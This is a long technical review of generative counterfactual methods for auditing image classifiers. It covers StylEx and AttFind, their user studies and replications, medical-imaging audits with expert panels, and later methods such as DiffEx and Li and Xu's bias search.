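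Subset selection looks for a set of edits that together flip the label. Suppose image 2 in the invented table needs a rise of 2.5 to be labelled "dog". No single edit is enough, so the search keeps the best one, the open mouth, and then tries the others on the open-mouthed picture. If wider pupils now add 1.0, the total is 2.8, the label flips and the search stops. With ten attributes there are 1,023 combinations, but this greedy method needs at most 55 trials. Lang and colleagues show a leaf whose label changes from "sick" to "healthy" after three edits, each of which had only a small effect alone.

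A greedy search can overlook attributes that matter only in combination. Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024), in *Explaining in Diffusion*, found two such attributes for an age classifier. Changing the lip colour or the eye makeup alone barely moved the classifier's score, but changing both made it rate the face as much younger.

### Whether people can identify the attributes

A coordinate explains a decision only if a person can see what it does. Lang and colleagues tested whether people could by showing participants four animations. The two on the left showed the same coordinate changing in two different images. On the right, one animation showed that coordinate and the other showed a different one, and participants had to pick the match. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

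For comparison, the researchers used an ordinary StyleGAN2 and, following Wu and colleagues, selected the coordinates whose values differ most between the classes. The table gives the share of correct answers for the top six coordinates.

| Classifier | Wu and colleagues' selection | StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 0.783 | 0.960 |
| Perceived age | 0.850 | 0.983 |
| Leaves | 0.910 | 0.916 |
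| Cats and dogs | 0.650 | 0.933 |

Other participants described the most prominent change in one to four words. For all but one of the StylEx coordinates, every participant's description shared a word, such as "glasses". This was true for fewer than half of the comparison coordinates.

These results show that the edits look consistent from image to image and different from one another. They are weaker evidence that each edit changes only one thing. A coordinate that always thickened the eyebrows and slightly lightened the skin would pass the matching test, and asking people for the most prominent change draws their attention away from the skin. The study also did not include the retinal classifier, so it provides no evidence on whether people can recognise the edits in the domain where classifier-specific training mattered most.

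### How often up to ten edits flip the label

The next test measured whether changing the attributes is enough to change a classifier's decisions. All the classifiers used MobileNet, a compact network design, and were at least 95% accurate. For each classifier, the researchers took 1,000 random images and modified up to ten attributes. They also ran AttFind on an ordinary generator to separate the effect of the search from the effect of the training.

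| Classifier | Wu and colleagues' selection, ordinary generator | AttFind, ordinary generator | AttFind, classifier-specific generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Perceived age | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Perceived gender | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Wild cat species | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cats and dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |

On faces, nearly all of the gain comes from the search. Classifier-specific training adds only 0.5 points for gender and 0.9 points for age, and differences that small could easily be chance with 1,000 images. An ordinary face generator can already draw glasses, moustaches and eyebrows, which are apparently the features the classifiers use.

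The poor results for Wu and colleagues' selection are informative too. It finds coordinates that differ between, say, young and old faces, whether or not the classifier responds to them. The two kinds of coordinate evidently overlap less than one might expect. (Wu and colleagues had developed the method for editing, so this is not a failure at its own job.)

On retinas, the search achieves nothing without the special training, because the ordinary generator produces only healthy retinas and no coordinate adds a lesion. The results for leaves and wild cats fall in between. The comparison removes both the classifier's output as an input to the generator and the classifier term in the loss, so it can't show which one caused the difference.

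The cat and dog classifier has by far the lowest flip rate. Lang and colleagues attribute this to the many visual differences between the two classes, and report that changing 40 attributes flips 94% of the images. A low flip rate may therefore mean that a classifier uses many cues, so a few edits can't outweigh the rest. This makes it risky to rank classifiers by flip rate. The rate also depends on how far each edit shifts its coordinate, since larger shifts usually flip more labels.

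### What a flip proves

When an edit flips the label, the classifier has responded to something in the edited picture, but that does not mean the edited attribute distinguishes the classes in reality. Lang and Mosseri (2022) warn in *Introducing StylEx*, a Google blog post, that the method "explains a classifier, not reality".

The edited pictures show only that an open mouth raises this classifier's dog score. The same post invites readers to conclude from them that dogs are more likely than cats to have their mouths open. That may well be true, but showing it would require counting animals, or at least photographs. Kazimi and colleagues found that a collar made a classifier much more likely to label an animal a dog, perhaps because more of the dogs in its training photographs wore one. Nobody would infer from this that a collar makes an animal a dog, but the equivalent mistake would be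 harder to notice with an unfamiliar disease.

A flip may also be the correct response. Flips were suspicious in the smile audit because the mouth was supposed to stay the same, but StylEx has no such requirement. Its leading attributes for the retinal classifier were exudates and cotton-wool spots, which are pale patches on the retina. For the leaf classifier, they were the colour at the base of the leaf and rot at its tip. A classifier should respond to signs of disease like these. But in Atad and colleagues' work on X-rays, one edit that moved an image towards "enlarged heart" added a pacemaker. A pacemaker is evidence of heart trouble but not of an enlarged heart, and a classifier that relies on it may miss untreated patients. StylEx can reveal both kinds of attribute, so the auditor has to judge whether the classifier should be using each one.

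The match with known disease signs is encouraging, but it is a limited test. The researchers knew what a diseased retina looks like when they named the edits, and AttFind leaves some attributes off its list. Even with exudates near the top of that list, the classifier could still depend on something irrelevant, such as the brightness of the scan.

### Could the generator carry a signal that people overlook?

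The classifier term rewards the generator for any picture that gets the right score. The generator could achieve this by drawing exudates, or by adding a faint pattern that people do not notice but that changes the classifier's output. In the second case, it would be producing adversarial examples.

Something similar happened with CycleGAN, which trains one network to turn pictures from one kind into another and a second network to turn them back, with a penalty if the final picture differs from the first. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The map showed the area as solid grey, yet the second network put every dot back in place. Amplifying the map's contrast revealed a fine, faint signal that carried the missing details. Adding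 noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as any noise could, and saving the map as a JPEG destroyed it.

Chu and colleagues drew a general warning from this about losses that pass one network's output through another, and the classifier term in StylEx is such a loss. The generator also receives the classifier's output directly, so it has the target score for its picture without having to find the disease in the photograph. The reconstruction term offers little protection, because a faint pattern adds very little to the pixel distance. The discriminator might learn to detect the pattern, but CycleGAN's discriminators did not prevent the hidden signal there.

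StylEx has an advantage over CycleGAN in one respect, because its classifier is fixed, while CycleGAN's second network was learning at the same time and became more sensitive to the hidden signal as training went on. However, ordinary classifiers are already vulnerable to small perturbations. More robust classifiers are often much less accurate, as *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) points out.

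The user study shows that the top coordinates have visible effects, but not that these effects flip the label. A coordinate could thicken the eyebrows and also add a faint pattern that flips the label, and participants would still answer "eyebrows".

The comparison with the ordinary generator is better evidence, at least for faces. That generator never received the classifier's output, so its training did not encourage it to learn a hidden signal, yet edits to its coordinates flipped nearly as many labels. Hidden signals are therefore not needed to explain the results on faces, and an auditor of a face classifier could avoid most of the problem by using an ordinary generator and still flip nearly as many labels. On leaves, the ordinary generator flipped 58.2% of images, and StylEx's 33-point advantage could come from better-drawn disease, hidden signals or both. On retinas, the ordinary generator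 flipped nothing, so the comparison can't separate these explanations. Better drawing seems more likely there because the edited scans visibly contain exudates, but nobody has shown that the exudates alone cause the flip.

An auditor could check this easily. If the flip depends on a faint, fine pattern, the flip should disappear after JPEG compression or slight noise. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) added a filter to CycleGAN that removes the finest detail from generated microscope images, and the same kind of filter would work here. The auditor should also filter the unedited picture, because filtering may change the score by blurring real lesions. A more direct test is to paint exudates onto a healthy scan by hand and see whether the classifier's output changes.

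### Two partial replications

The StylEx team released its search code and one trained model, for perceived age, but could not release the training code because it depended on Google's internal software. Van de Geijn and colleagues rebuilt the system in another programming framework and copied the released model's weights into it. AttFind returned the same top four attributes. They also repeated the matching test with 30 participants, who were correct 94% of the time for perceived gender and 97.8% for perceived age, close to the original figures. For age, however, the participants saw animations from the StylEx team's supplementary material. The age result therefore confirms that people can recognise those animations, but it does not show that a new training run would produce equally clear ones.

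The results differed for one face, whose probability was 17% in the published figure but 39% with both the rebuilt version and the original team's code.

Training was the harder part. Van de Geijn and colleagues tried it on small images of handwritten 8s and 9s, and in some runs the reconstructions stayed poor. One model converged, but it had trained alongside a classifier that labelled every digit an 8. They acknowledge that the model had in effect trained without a classifier, since this one provided no information. They therefore could not test whether classifier-specific training works.

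Van der Vleuten, Radusinović and colleagues (2022) trained new models from scratch on three datasets for their replication, *[Re] Explaining in Style*. They report that the attributes are distinct, sufficient to flip predictions and, "to a certain degree", identifiable by the 54 people in their user study. Their images had much lower resolution and poorer quality, so they do not compare their numbers directly with the original paper's.

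Editing more attributes also made the pictures less realistic, as measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance, which rises as a set of generated images departs from a set of real ones. This makes the headline flip rates weaker evidence, because they allow up to ten edits per image. A label that flips after one realistic edit is good evidence about how the classifier treats photographs, but after ten edits the label may flip partly because the picture is unlike any the classifier would encounter in use.

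Neither team repeated the retinal experiment, so the most striking result, the rise from 0% to 100%, still rests on the original study.

### Later methods and what they give up

Most successors to StylEx try to avoid training a generator for each classifier and having people name the attributes afterwards. DiffEx, the method in *Explaining in Diffusion*, avoids both. A vision-language model produces a hierarchy of attributes, such as "beard" with "goatee" under it. A diffusion model then makes each edit, and the search expands only the branches that change the classifier's output most. Because the diffusion model has already learned from many kinds of images, the method also works on whole scenes. For instance, adding a tractor made a classifier rate a place as more rural.

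However, DiffEx can test only the features on its list. Kazimi and colleagues acknowledge that the list may miss features in specialised fields, where an auditor most needs a search. They also report that some edits change more than the intended attribute. Fifty participants rated the edits about 3.2 out of 5 for avoiding unrelated changes, for both faces and birds.

The DiffEx paper's comparison with StylEx is less favourable to DiffEx than it looks. Thirty-five people chose, from four options, the attribute that best explained an edited picture of a bird. They were right 88.4% of the time with DiffEx, 76.5% with StylEx and 53% with Grad-CAM heatmaps. But the DiffEx pictures had the attribute's name beside them, and the StylEx pictures did not. The caption may account for the entire 12-point advantage, and it is surprising that people who saw it didn't score closer to 100%. Another comparison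 lists ten retinal attributes for DiffEx and four for StylEx, but the StylEx count includes only the attributes its researchers had published, which were just the top few.

*Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (Baia and Cavallaro, 2025) tests a classifier without generating pictures. The classifier decides whether a photograph is private or public from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the photograph's content in the same space as text. To test whether a baby in the photograph matters, the method subtracts the direction for "baby" from the embedding and runs the classifier again. This needs no extra training and avoids visual artefacts, but it works only for classifiers that take such embeddings as input, and the auditor has no edited picture to inspect for side effects. Removing "baby", for example, also weakened related concepts such as "one year old".

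*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* also works without a trained generator, so a generator cannot confound the result. It builds its edits from the parts of the image that an analysis of the classifier has already identified as causing the decision. Adversarial changes remain a problem because the classifier guides the edits.

In *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, He and Gori (2026) keep StyleGAN2 but exclude the classifier, arguing that methods that depend on it inherit its weaknesses, including its shortcuts. Their method compares two sets of medical images and learns which features separate them. Because the generator never receives a signal from the classifier, training does not reward it for hiding one in its images. The edits show how the two sets differ, and an auditor can then test whether the classifier responds to those differences. But if the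 classifier also responds to a feature that is equally common in both sets, the method is not trained to show that feature, so the auditor will not find out.

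## StylEx on medical images, with experts judging the findings

In the first retinal test of StylEx, the leading attributes were signs of disease that eye doctors already knew. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) applied the method to eight medical classifiers. Several of these make predictions that clinicians are not trained to make, such as estimating blood sugar from a photograph of the eye. The researchers could not rely on textbooks to interpret the edits for these classifiers, so they showed the edits to a panel of clinicians, social scientists and engineers. A medical journal published the study in 2024.

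### Eight classifiers of uneven quality

The work has four stages: train a classifier, train a StylEx generator for it, extract the attributes that most change the classifier's output, and have the panel interpret them.

The first stage also tests whether the images contain enough information for the task. The researchers wanted an AUC of about 0.8 or more. The AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random patient with the condition higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

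| Image | Prediction | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| External eye photograph | Cataract | 0.873 |
| External eye photograph | Low haemoglobin (below 11 g/dL) | 0.791 |
| External eye photograph | HbA1c of 9% or more (poorly controlled blood sugar) | 0.702 |
| Retinal photograph | Self-reported sex | 0.939 |
| Retinal photograph | High systolic blood pressure | 0.778 |
| Retinal photograph | Smoker | 0.708 |
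| Chest X-ray | Abnormal | 0.969 |
| Chest X-ray | Self-reported race (Black or not) | 0.961 |

Four of the eight classifiers score below 0.8, with those for blood sugar and smoking well below. An auditor can still examine what a weak classifier relies on, but its attributes are poorer evidence about the disease itself.

Several of the panel's explanations depend on where the images came from. The external eye photographs came from a screening programme in Los Angeles for people with diabetes, most of them uninsured or on low incomes. The retinal photographs came from British volunteers aged 40 to 69. The X-rays for the abnormality task came from India and the United States, and those for the race task came from critical care units at one Boston hospital.

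### From 5,952 coordinates to 15 attributes

Training a generator took eight days on four of Google's TPU chips. The search that followed was simpler than AttFind. The researchers discarded the 2,048 of StyleSpace's 5,952 coordinates that were in the first two layers, because these tended to make coarse and often unrealistic changes. They moved each remaining coordinate up and down by four standard deviations on 1,000 images, and counted the images whose predicted probability changed by more than 0.15. To pass, a coordinate had to cause a change that large in roughly 10% of the images in both classes or 20% in one, and raising and lowering it had to push the prediction in opposite directions.

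AttFind can leave out an influential attribute because another one already covers the same images. This search avoids that problem, but its steps are large. If a coordinate follows a normal distribution, only about one image in 30,000 has a value more than four standard deviations above the average, so some edits may test the classifier on images it would almost never receive.

Forty-two attributes passed, but the panel had time for only 15. One expert in each field picked these for being clear, distinct from the others and physiologically plausible. Because the last criterion favours known signs of disease, the panel's verdicts can't show how often these classifiers depend on something irrelevant.

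### Testing for age and sex

An attribute may change a prediction because it shows the disease, or because it shows the patient's age or sex, which are associated with the disease. To detect the second case, Lang and colleagues replaced most of the classifiers with versions with several outputs, called heads. One head predicts the condition, and the others predict known confounders, usually sex and whether the patient is over 60. The generator receives all the outputs and must preserve them in its reconstructions.

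The search still selects attributes by their effect on the main prediction. For each selected attribute, the researchers then measure the effect on every head k, which one can write as

$$\Delta_k = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[f_k(x'_{\text{edited}}) - f_k(x')\big]$$

where x′ is the unedited reconstruction. An attribute that raises both the low-haemoglobin score and the "female" score may be affecting the first because the classifier associates low haemoglobin with women.

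This provides a warning but not a correction. Anaemia is more common in women of reproductive age, so a classifier could learn to treat a genuine sign of anaemia as weak evidence that the patient is female. That sign would then raise both scores too. Retraining also changes the classifier being audited. Because the heads share most of the network, training one to recognise sex may make features such as makeup easier for the others to use. The original single-purpose classifier might have relied on those features less.

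The method also covers only confounders that someone has named. The retinal sex classifier had one extra head, for age, and the X-ray abnormality classifier had none.

### How the panel worked

The panel's nine members included a radiologist, an ophthalmologist, a researcher who studies how people use medical devices, two social scientists trained in epidemiology, and the AI researchers who had built the models (Bennett, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024, *Interdisciplinary Expertise to Advance Equitable Explainable AI*).

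For each attribute, the panel saw five animated images and the changes in the classifier's prediction. The clinicians first agreed with the AI researchers on a plain description, such as "eyelid margins become paler", and looked for a medical explanation. The social scientists then added evidence for or against it and asked how the data had been collected. Finally, the whole panel proposed reasons why the attribute might help the classifier and tried to agree on a summary.

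The 15 attributes fall into four groups:

| Interpretation | Attribute and the prediction it favours |
|---|---|
| Known medical sign | Spokes in the lens (cataract); dimmer reflection from the retina (cataract); fainter vessels on the white of the eye (low haemoglobin); wider retinal veins (smoker); narrower retinal arteries (high blood pressure); enlarged left ventricle (abnormal X-ray); wider central chest or prominent aorta (abnormal X-ray) |
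| Possibly new | Paler eyelid margins (high HbA1c); more visible vessels behind the retina (male) |
| Probable confounding or selection | Thicker eyeliner (low haemoglobin); thinner corneal arcus, a ring at the edge of the cornea (high HbA1c); altered exposure (abnormal X-ray); lower collarbones (Black); smaller upper lungs (Black) |
| Unresolved | More conspicuous bones (Black) |

The study is inconsistent about exposure. According to its results section, over-exposed, darker X-rays raised the "abnormal" score, but according to the abstract and discussion, under-exposed ones did. The panel's explanation was that hospitals use portable machines at the bedside for sicker patients, and these machines produce more variable exposures. That explanation fits either account, but an engineer would need to know the direction to correct the fault.

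### A sign of anaemia and a line of makeup

The low-haemoglobin classifier appeared in two groups. When an edit made the blood vessels on the white of the eye fainter, the classifier's score for low haemoglobin rose. The panel recognised this as conjunctival pallor, a well-known sign of anaemia that occurs when the vessels carry less oxygenated blood. The panel thought lighting was an unlikely explanation for the faint vessels because the clinics had used the same camera and procedure throughout.

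Another edit thickened the eyeliner, and the score rose again. The machine learning researchers described the change as "eye makeup". The ophthalmologist suggested that makeup was a stand-in for sex, since women wear it more often and have lower haemoglobin on average. The eyeliner edit also raised the sex head's "female" score, which supported this idea. Other panel members noticed that the edit changed only black eyeliner, and asked whether the effect would be the same on darker skin or with lighter eyeliner. They proposed repeating the analysis within one sex.

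Lang and colleagues argue that reviewers with only technical or clinical training would probably have missed some of these associations. Their best-known example gives this limited support, since a clinician had already identified the main confounder. The social scientists defined the attribute more narrowly and suggested who else the classifier might fail on. No separate panel of only clinicians reviewed the same edits, so the study can't show how much the non-clinicians added.

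### A possible sign of high blood sugar

Paler eyelid margins raised the score for high HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months. The panel suggested that the edit showed disease of the meibomian glands, the oil glands along the edge of the eyelid. Other researchers had found this disease more often in people with diabetes.

However, everyone in these photographs already had diabetes. A higher rate of gland disease among diabetics in general doesn't explain how the classifier could separate patients with very high blood sugar from the others. The disease would also have to worsen as blood sugar rises. The panel listed other possible causes, including medication, irritants, hygiene and cosmetics, and Lang and colleagues warn against using the sign alone for screening. To test the gland explanation, doctors would need to examine the glands directly and compare their condition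 with measured HbA1c, ideally among patients of similar age and sex.

### Two explanations that pointed the wrong way

The panel sometimes had plausible reasons to expect the opposite of the result. Corneal arcus becomes more common with age, so before seeing which way the score moved, the medical experts expected a thicker ring to go with worse blood sugar, but it lowered the HbA1c score. Researchers who knew the screening programme found a likely reason. The programme refers patients with serious diabetic eye disease elsewhere, so the older patients who remain in it tend to be the healthier ones. Plots of HbA1c and eye disease against age supported this explanation.

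The classifier also associated low collarbones with the "Black" prediction, whereas the panel had expected high ones. Portable X-rays, which pass from front to back through a patient in bed, tend to show the collarbones higher than standard X-rays of a standing patient do. Black patients in the United States have higher hospitalisation rates, so the panel expected more of their images to be portable. Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in a Google blog post with the same title as the study, report that the dataset explained the direction of the association. In the Boston hospital's data, 68.9% of the images of Black patients were front-to-back, compared with 75.9% for white patients.

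The difference is in the right direction but small. The published counts for all four racial groups imply that a classifier using only the X-ray view would have an AUC of about 0.53, compared with 0.961 for the real classifier. The view can therefore account for very little of the classifier's ability to predict race, though collarbone position may carry other information.

Both episodes show how easily experts can find a plausible explanation for an effect in either direction. Asking them to predict the direction before they see it, as happened with the arcus, helps guard against this. An auditor could also mix in some coordinates that hardly affect the classifier. If the panel explained those just as convincingly, its other explanations would deserve less trust.

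### Why the findings are hypotheses

Lang and colleagues say that their method cannot establish causes, because three standard assumptions of causal inference do not hold. *Consistency* requires a well-defined change whose effect matches what happens when the attribute occurs naturally. *Exchangeability* requires patients with and without the attribute to be comparable in other respects, but eyeliner wearers differ from other patients in sex and age. *Positivity* requires every relevant kind of patient to have some chance of being in either group. The panel raised a similar problem with smoking, because a dataset of smokers without cardiovascular disease would be hard to find. A single photograph also doesn't show whether the supposed cause came before the effect.

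The panel was most careful about race. Bones that stand out more on an X-ray may be denser, and in earlier research average bone density differed between racial groups. But the panel would not conclude that the cause was biological, since nutrition, environment and other unmeasured factors also affect bone. It was similarly cautious about large upper lungs, which lowered the "Black" score. These can indicate chronic lung disease, but in some studies doctors screened Black patients for it less often, which makes the recorded rates unreliable.

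This caution applies to claims about patients. If the eyeliner edit changed nothing else that affects the classifier's output, it supports a causal claim about the classifier, which is more important for an audit.

The experts could not interpret some of the attributes, even when the animation made the change visible. StyleGAN works best on standardised images and can perform poorly on others, such as skin photographs taken at different distances and in different light.

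### Chest X-rays checked against a list

Atad and colleagues, who sped up the search by testing a few principal directions instead of thousands of coordinates, gave their radiologists a more structured task. They trained separate classifiers and generators for an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs and partial lung collapse, using the public CheXpert collection. Before judging any edits, the radiologists wrote down the main signs of each condition and possible secondary findings. The researchers then took ten images that the classifier called healthy, moved each along the three most influential directions, and asked the radiologists which listed signs had appeared.

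Most of the main signs appeared. Writing the list first limits the temptation to explain whatever the picture happens to show, and the Google panel had no comparable safeguard. But a list of disease signs gives radiologists little chance to report a change in exposure or patient position.

The radiologists often found several signs in images edited along a single direction. They could therefore confirm that an edit looked like the disease, but could not tell which sign had changed the classifier's answer. Ten images per condition is also a small sample, and the evaluation included no unedited images to show how often the radiologists would have ticked a sign without an edit.

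### Edited retinas that doctors could not pick out

A generated image can contain the right signs and still look artificial. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) tested realism directly in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*. They added noise to a retinal photograph and used a diffusion model to remove it. During this removal, a classifier's gradients steered the image towards "diseased" or "healthy", and a penalty kept it close to the original.

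Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers looked at sets of three images and tried to find the computer-generated one. They succeeded 36.3% of the time, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. With an older method that edits pixels without a generative model, the ophthalmologists succeeded 90.4% of the time.

In a second test, five ophthalmologists graded 20 real and 20 edited photographs for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. They graded 81% of the real images and 78% of the edited ones correctly, counting an edited image's target class as the right answer. The difference is small, but the confidence interval also includes an accuracy of about 64% on edited images. The researchers chose the 20 edited photographs from those that had fooled more than half of the participants in the first test, so the result applies to their most realistic images.

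Gradients from the ordinary classifier often produced barely visible lesions, so the researchers trained a second classifier to resist adversarial changes and combined the gradients of the two. The second classifier gave clearer lesions but was less accurate (74.4% against 80.7%, averaged over the two classes). The final pictures flip the ordinary classifier's label, but their lesions partly reflect what the second classifier learned, so they may make the ordinary classifier look more medically sensible to an auditor than it is.

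Edits of OCT scans, which show the retina in cross-section, were less convincing. The ophthalmologists beat chance for every class, and picked out 66.7% of the diseased scans that the model had edited to look healthy. These edits filled the cavities left by disease with normal-looking tissue but did not restore the retina's thickness. Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model may be unable to make such a large structural change, or that the classifier may rely on texture and ignore thickness. Only the second would be a flaw in the classifier, and the pictures can't show which is right. An auditor could find out by changing the thickness alone and measuring the classifier's response.

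The researchers mainly have patient education and medical training in mind, but they also mention auditing. Realism matters more for education and training than for auditing, because an edit that looks real to every ophthalmologist may still carry a hidden signal.

### Does a method without a classifier still audit one?

Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis, the classifier-free method of He and Gori, compares two sets of images, X and Y, such as OCT scans showing two different diseases. It splits each image's latent code w into a common part c, which the two sets share, and a salient part s, which is specific to one set. To edit an image from X, it replaces the salient part with one from Y:

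$$w_x \approx c_x + s_x, \qquad x_{\text{edited}} = G(c_x + s_y)$$

If one set is healthy, only the diseased set needs a salient part. Training requires the two parts to add up to the original code. It also penalises the common part if a second network can use it to tell which set the image came from, or if a third can use it to predict the salient part. On brain scans with and without tumours, the separation was good but incomplete. A simple classifier identified the set correctly 95% of the time from the salient part and 58% of the time from the common part, where perfect separation would give 50%.

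A separately trained image classifier labelled 95.3% of the scans with added tumours as having tumours, and 91.4% of those with tumours removed as healthy. He and Gori present these flip rates as evidence that the edits work, so they assume that the classifier is right. An auditor assumes instead that the edits are right and uses them to judge the classifier, so the same flip rate can't support both conclusions.

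Suppose all the tumour scans came from a scanner that makes brighter images. The salient part would contain both the tumour and the brightness, and swapping it would change both. A classifier that recognises tumours would change its prediction, and so would one that only measures brightness. The method by itself therefore describes how two datasets differ. He and Gori also acknowledge that, without strong assumptions, it is not guaranteed to recover the true underlying factors and does not discover causes.

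An auditor can still use the method to compare several classifiers fairly on the same edited images, because no classifier influenced the edits. To learn what each classifier relies on, the auditor would have to divide the salient part into separate attributes and change one at a time, for instance by brightening a healthy scan without adding a tumour.

Unlike StylEx, *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* builds its edits from the classifier alone, on the grounds that using a generator means explaining one black box with another. For a healthy image, the method finds the most similar image that the classifier labels diseased and extracts a minimal set of pixels that is enough for that label. It then shifts a patch of the healthy image towards those pixel values until the label changes. This tests the classifier, but it doesn't show whether the pattern that changed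 the label is common among patients.

To establish that a classifier has learned a shortcut from its training data, an auditor needs evidence from both the data and the classifier. In the eyeliner problem, comparing eye photographs from patients with low and normal haemoglobin would probably show more eyeliner in the first group, whether or not any classifier used it. Searching for the pixels that led a classifier to predict low haemoglobin might find a dark line along the eyelid, but would not show that women have lower haemoglobin and wear more eyeliner.

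## Searching the latent space for a bias nobody has named

StylEx can reveal an attribute that nobody suspected, but the auditor has to train a new generator for every classifier. Li and Xu (2021), in *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, used existing generators and found the latent direction by optimisation. Their goal was also narrower than explaining a decision, since they sought only an attribute that changes the prediction other than the one the classifier is meant to detect, such as age for a gender classifier.

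### Optimising a direction without labels

Earlier auditors fitted a hyperplane to labelled latent codes. Nobody can label an unknown attribute, so Li and Xu start with a random hyperplane, with normal vector w_b and offset o_b, and adjust both while the generator G and the classifier f stay fixed. They draw a random code, project it onto the hyperplane to get a starting point z₀, and generate a row of N images along the normal. The classifier's score for image i is

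$$p_i = f\Big(G\big(z_0 + \alpha_i \tfrac{w_b}{\lVert w_b\rVert}\big)\Big)$$

For faces, N was 6 and the steps α ran from −3 to 3. The total-variation loss is low when the score changes a lot between neighbouring images:

$$\mathcal{L}_V = -\log \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} \lvert p_{i+1} - p_i \rvert$$

In an invented example, moving along one direction gives classifier scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.30. The changes between successive scores are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.20, their mean is 0.20, and the loss is −log 0.20, or about 1.61. A direction that hardly affects the classifier might give 0.90, 0.88, 0.89 and 0.87, for a loss of about 4.09. The optimiser would therefore turn the hyperplane towards the first direction.

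Because the loss uses absolute changes, opposite effects on different faces don't cancel out, whereas in score sensitivity they do. But using absolute changes also rewards erratic scores. The sequence 0.90, 0.30, 0.90, 0.30 has the same first and last scores as the first example and a much better loss, 0.51, although a person would have trouble saying what such a row of images had in common. The loss also has no term that favors realistic images.

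### The penalty as printed

On its own, this loss has an obvious solution. The surest way to move a gender classifier's score is to change the apparent gender. Li and Xu therefore add a penalty on overlap with the target direction w_t and with the directions w_k of any biases the auditor already knows about:

$$\mathcal{L}_\perp = w_b^\top w_t + \sum_{k} w_b^\top w_k, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_V + \lambda \mathcal{L}_\perp$$

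These directions come from labelled data, so the method still needs labels for everything except the unknown attribute. The weight λ was 10 or 100, depending on the experiment.

As printed, the penalty does not make w_b perpendicular to the target direction w_t. If w_t is (1, 0), a perpendicular w_b of (0, 1) gives a penalty of 0, but (−1, 0) gives −1, which counts as better because it is lower. The vector (−1, 0) is the target direction reversed, so it produces the same kind of images in the opposite order, with the same total variation. Making the vector longer lowers the penalty further, to −10 for (−10, 0), without changing the first loss, which divides by the length. Positive and negative overlaps can also cancel in the sum.

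Li and Xu's conference version has the same formula. In the appendix, they discuss overlap with the target in terms of absolute cosines, but they don't correct the formula or explain how the penalty treats negative products. Their results suggest that the experiments used a different formula. On faces, the average absolute cosine between the discovered and target directions was 0.002, whereas minimising the printed formula with λ at 100 should have pushed it towards 1. Anyone rewriting the method should scale w_b to unit length and square each product.

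### Planted biases in simple images

The first experiment used two image datasets in which every factor of variation is known. SmallNORB has photographs of toys from different angles and in different lighting, and dSprites has simple shapes of varying size and position. Li and Xu planted a bias by training each classifier on a skewed sample, such as one where large shapes were mostly hearts. The generators were five kinds of variational autoencoder (VAE), a model that learns to compress each image into a code, here ten numbers, and reconstruct the image from it.

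They compared their search with two ways of finding directions without labels. One uses the VAE's own coordinates, and the other uses the Hessian penalty to find directions whose effects on the image don't interact. For both, they discarded the direction closest to the target, then took the one that changed the classifier's output most. The table gives average absolute cosines, which should be high for the planted bias and low for the target.

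| Dataset | Method | Planted bias | Target | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmallNORB | VAE coordinates | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| SmallNORB | Hessian penalty | 0.24 | 0.26 | −0.02 |
| SmallNORB | Optimised hyperplane | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| dSprites | VAE coordinates | 0.11 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| dSprites | Hessian penalty | 0.23 | 0.25 | −0.02 |
| dSprites | Optimised hyperplane | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
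| Either | Random direction (calculated) | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

Li and Xu judge the methods mainly by the difference. Their method had the largest difference in 52% of the SmallNORB settings, compared with 32% for the Hessian penalty. On dSprites, the Hessian penalty had the largest difference more often, in 41% of the settings compared with 37% for their method.

The last row, which is not in their paper, gives the level expected by chance. In ten dimensions, a random direction has an average absolute cosine of about 0.26 with any fixed direction. By this measure, none of the methods came closer to the planted bias than chance, and the optimised hyperplane leads because it avoids the target. Strengthening the planted bias made little difference. On SmallNORB, the cosine was 0.23 when 75% of the training examples followed the biased pattern and 0.25 when 99% did.

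The search can succeed even when the cosine is low, because different directions can produce similar pictures. In one SmallNORB example, the planted bias was object category, and the toy visibly changed from a car into a plane even though the cosine was only 0.13. Asking people to name the planted attribute from the images would have been a better test, but the user study covered only the other two experiments.

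### Gender classifiers

For faces, Li and Xu trained one gender classifier on CelebA and another on FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 photographs. They searched the W space of two StyleGAN generators, giving four pairs of classifier and generator. Because they had not planted a bias, they had to construct an answer to check against, so they took the directions for age, smiling, glasses and pose from Shen and colleagues and treated whichever changed the classifier's output most as the correct one.

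The directions found had cosines of 0.05, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.28 with this supposed answer. In 512 dimensions, a random direction has an average absolute cosine of about 0.035, so only the last is clearly better than chance. But this is a strange way to grade a search for unnamed attributes, since finding a stronger bias outside the list of four would count as a mistake.

The total variation is more informative. The classifier's score changed by 0.11 or 0.12 per step along the discovered directions, compared with 0.06 to 0.10 for the strongest of the four named attributes and at most 0.05 for directions found with the Hessian penalty. So the search found directions that affect the classifier's score and are almost exactly perpendicular to the gender direction.

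That protection is weaker than it sounds. In three of the four pairs, moving along the gender direction changed the gender classifier's score by only 0.04 or 0.05 per step, less than half as much as moving along the discovered direction. Most likely, the gender direction captures only part of what makes a face look male or female. A direction perpendicular to it could still change the rest, in which case the classifier's score should change too.

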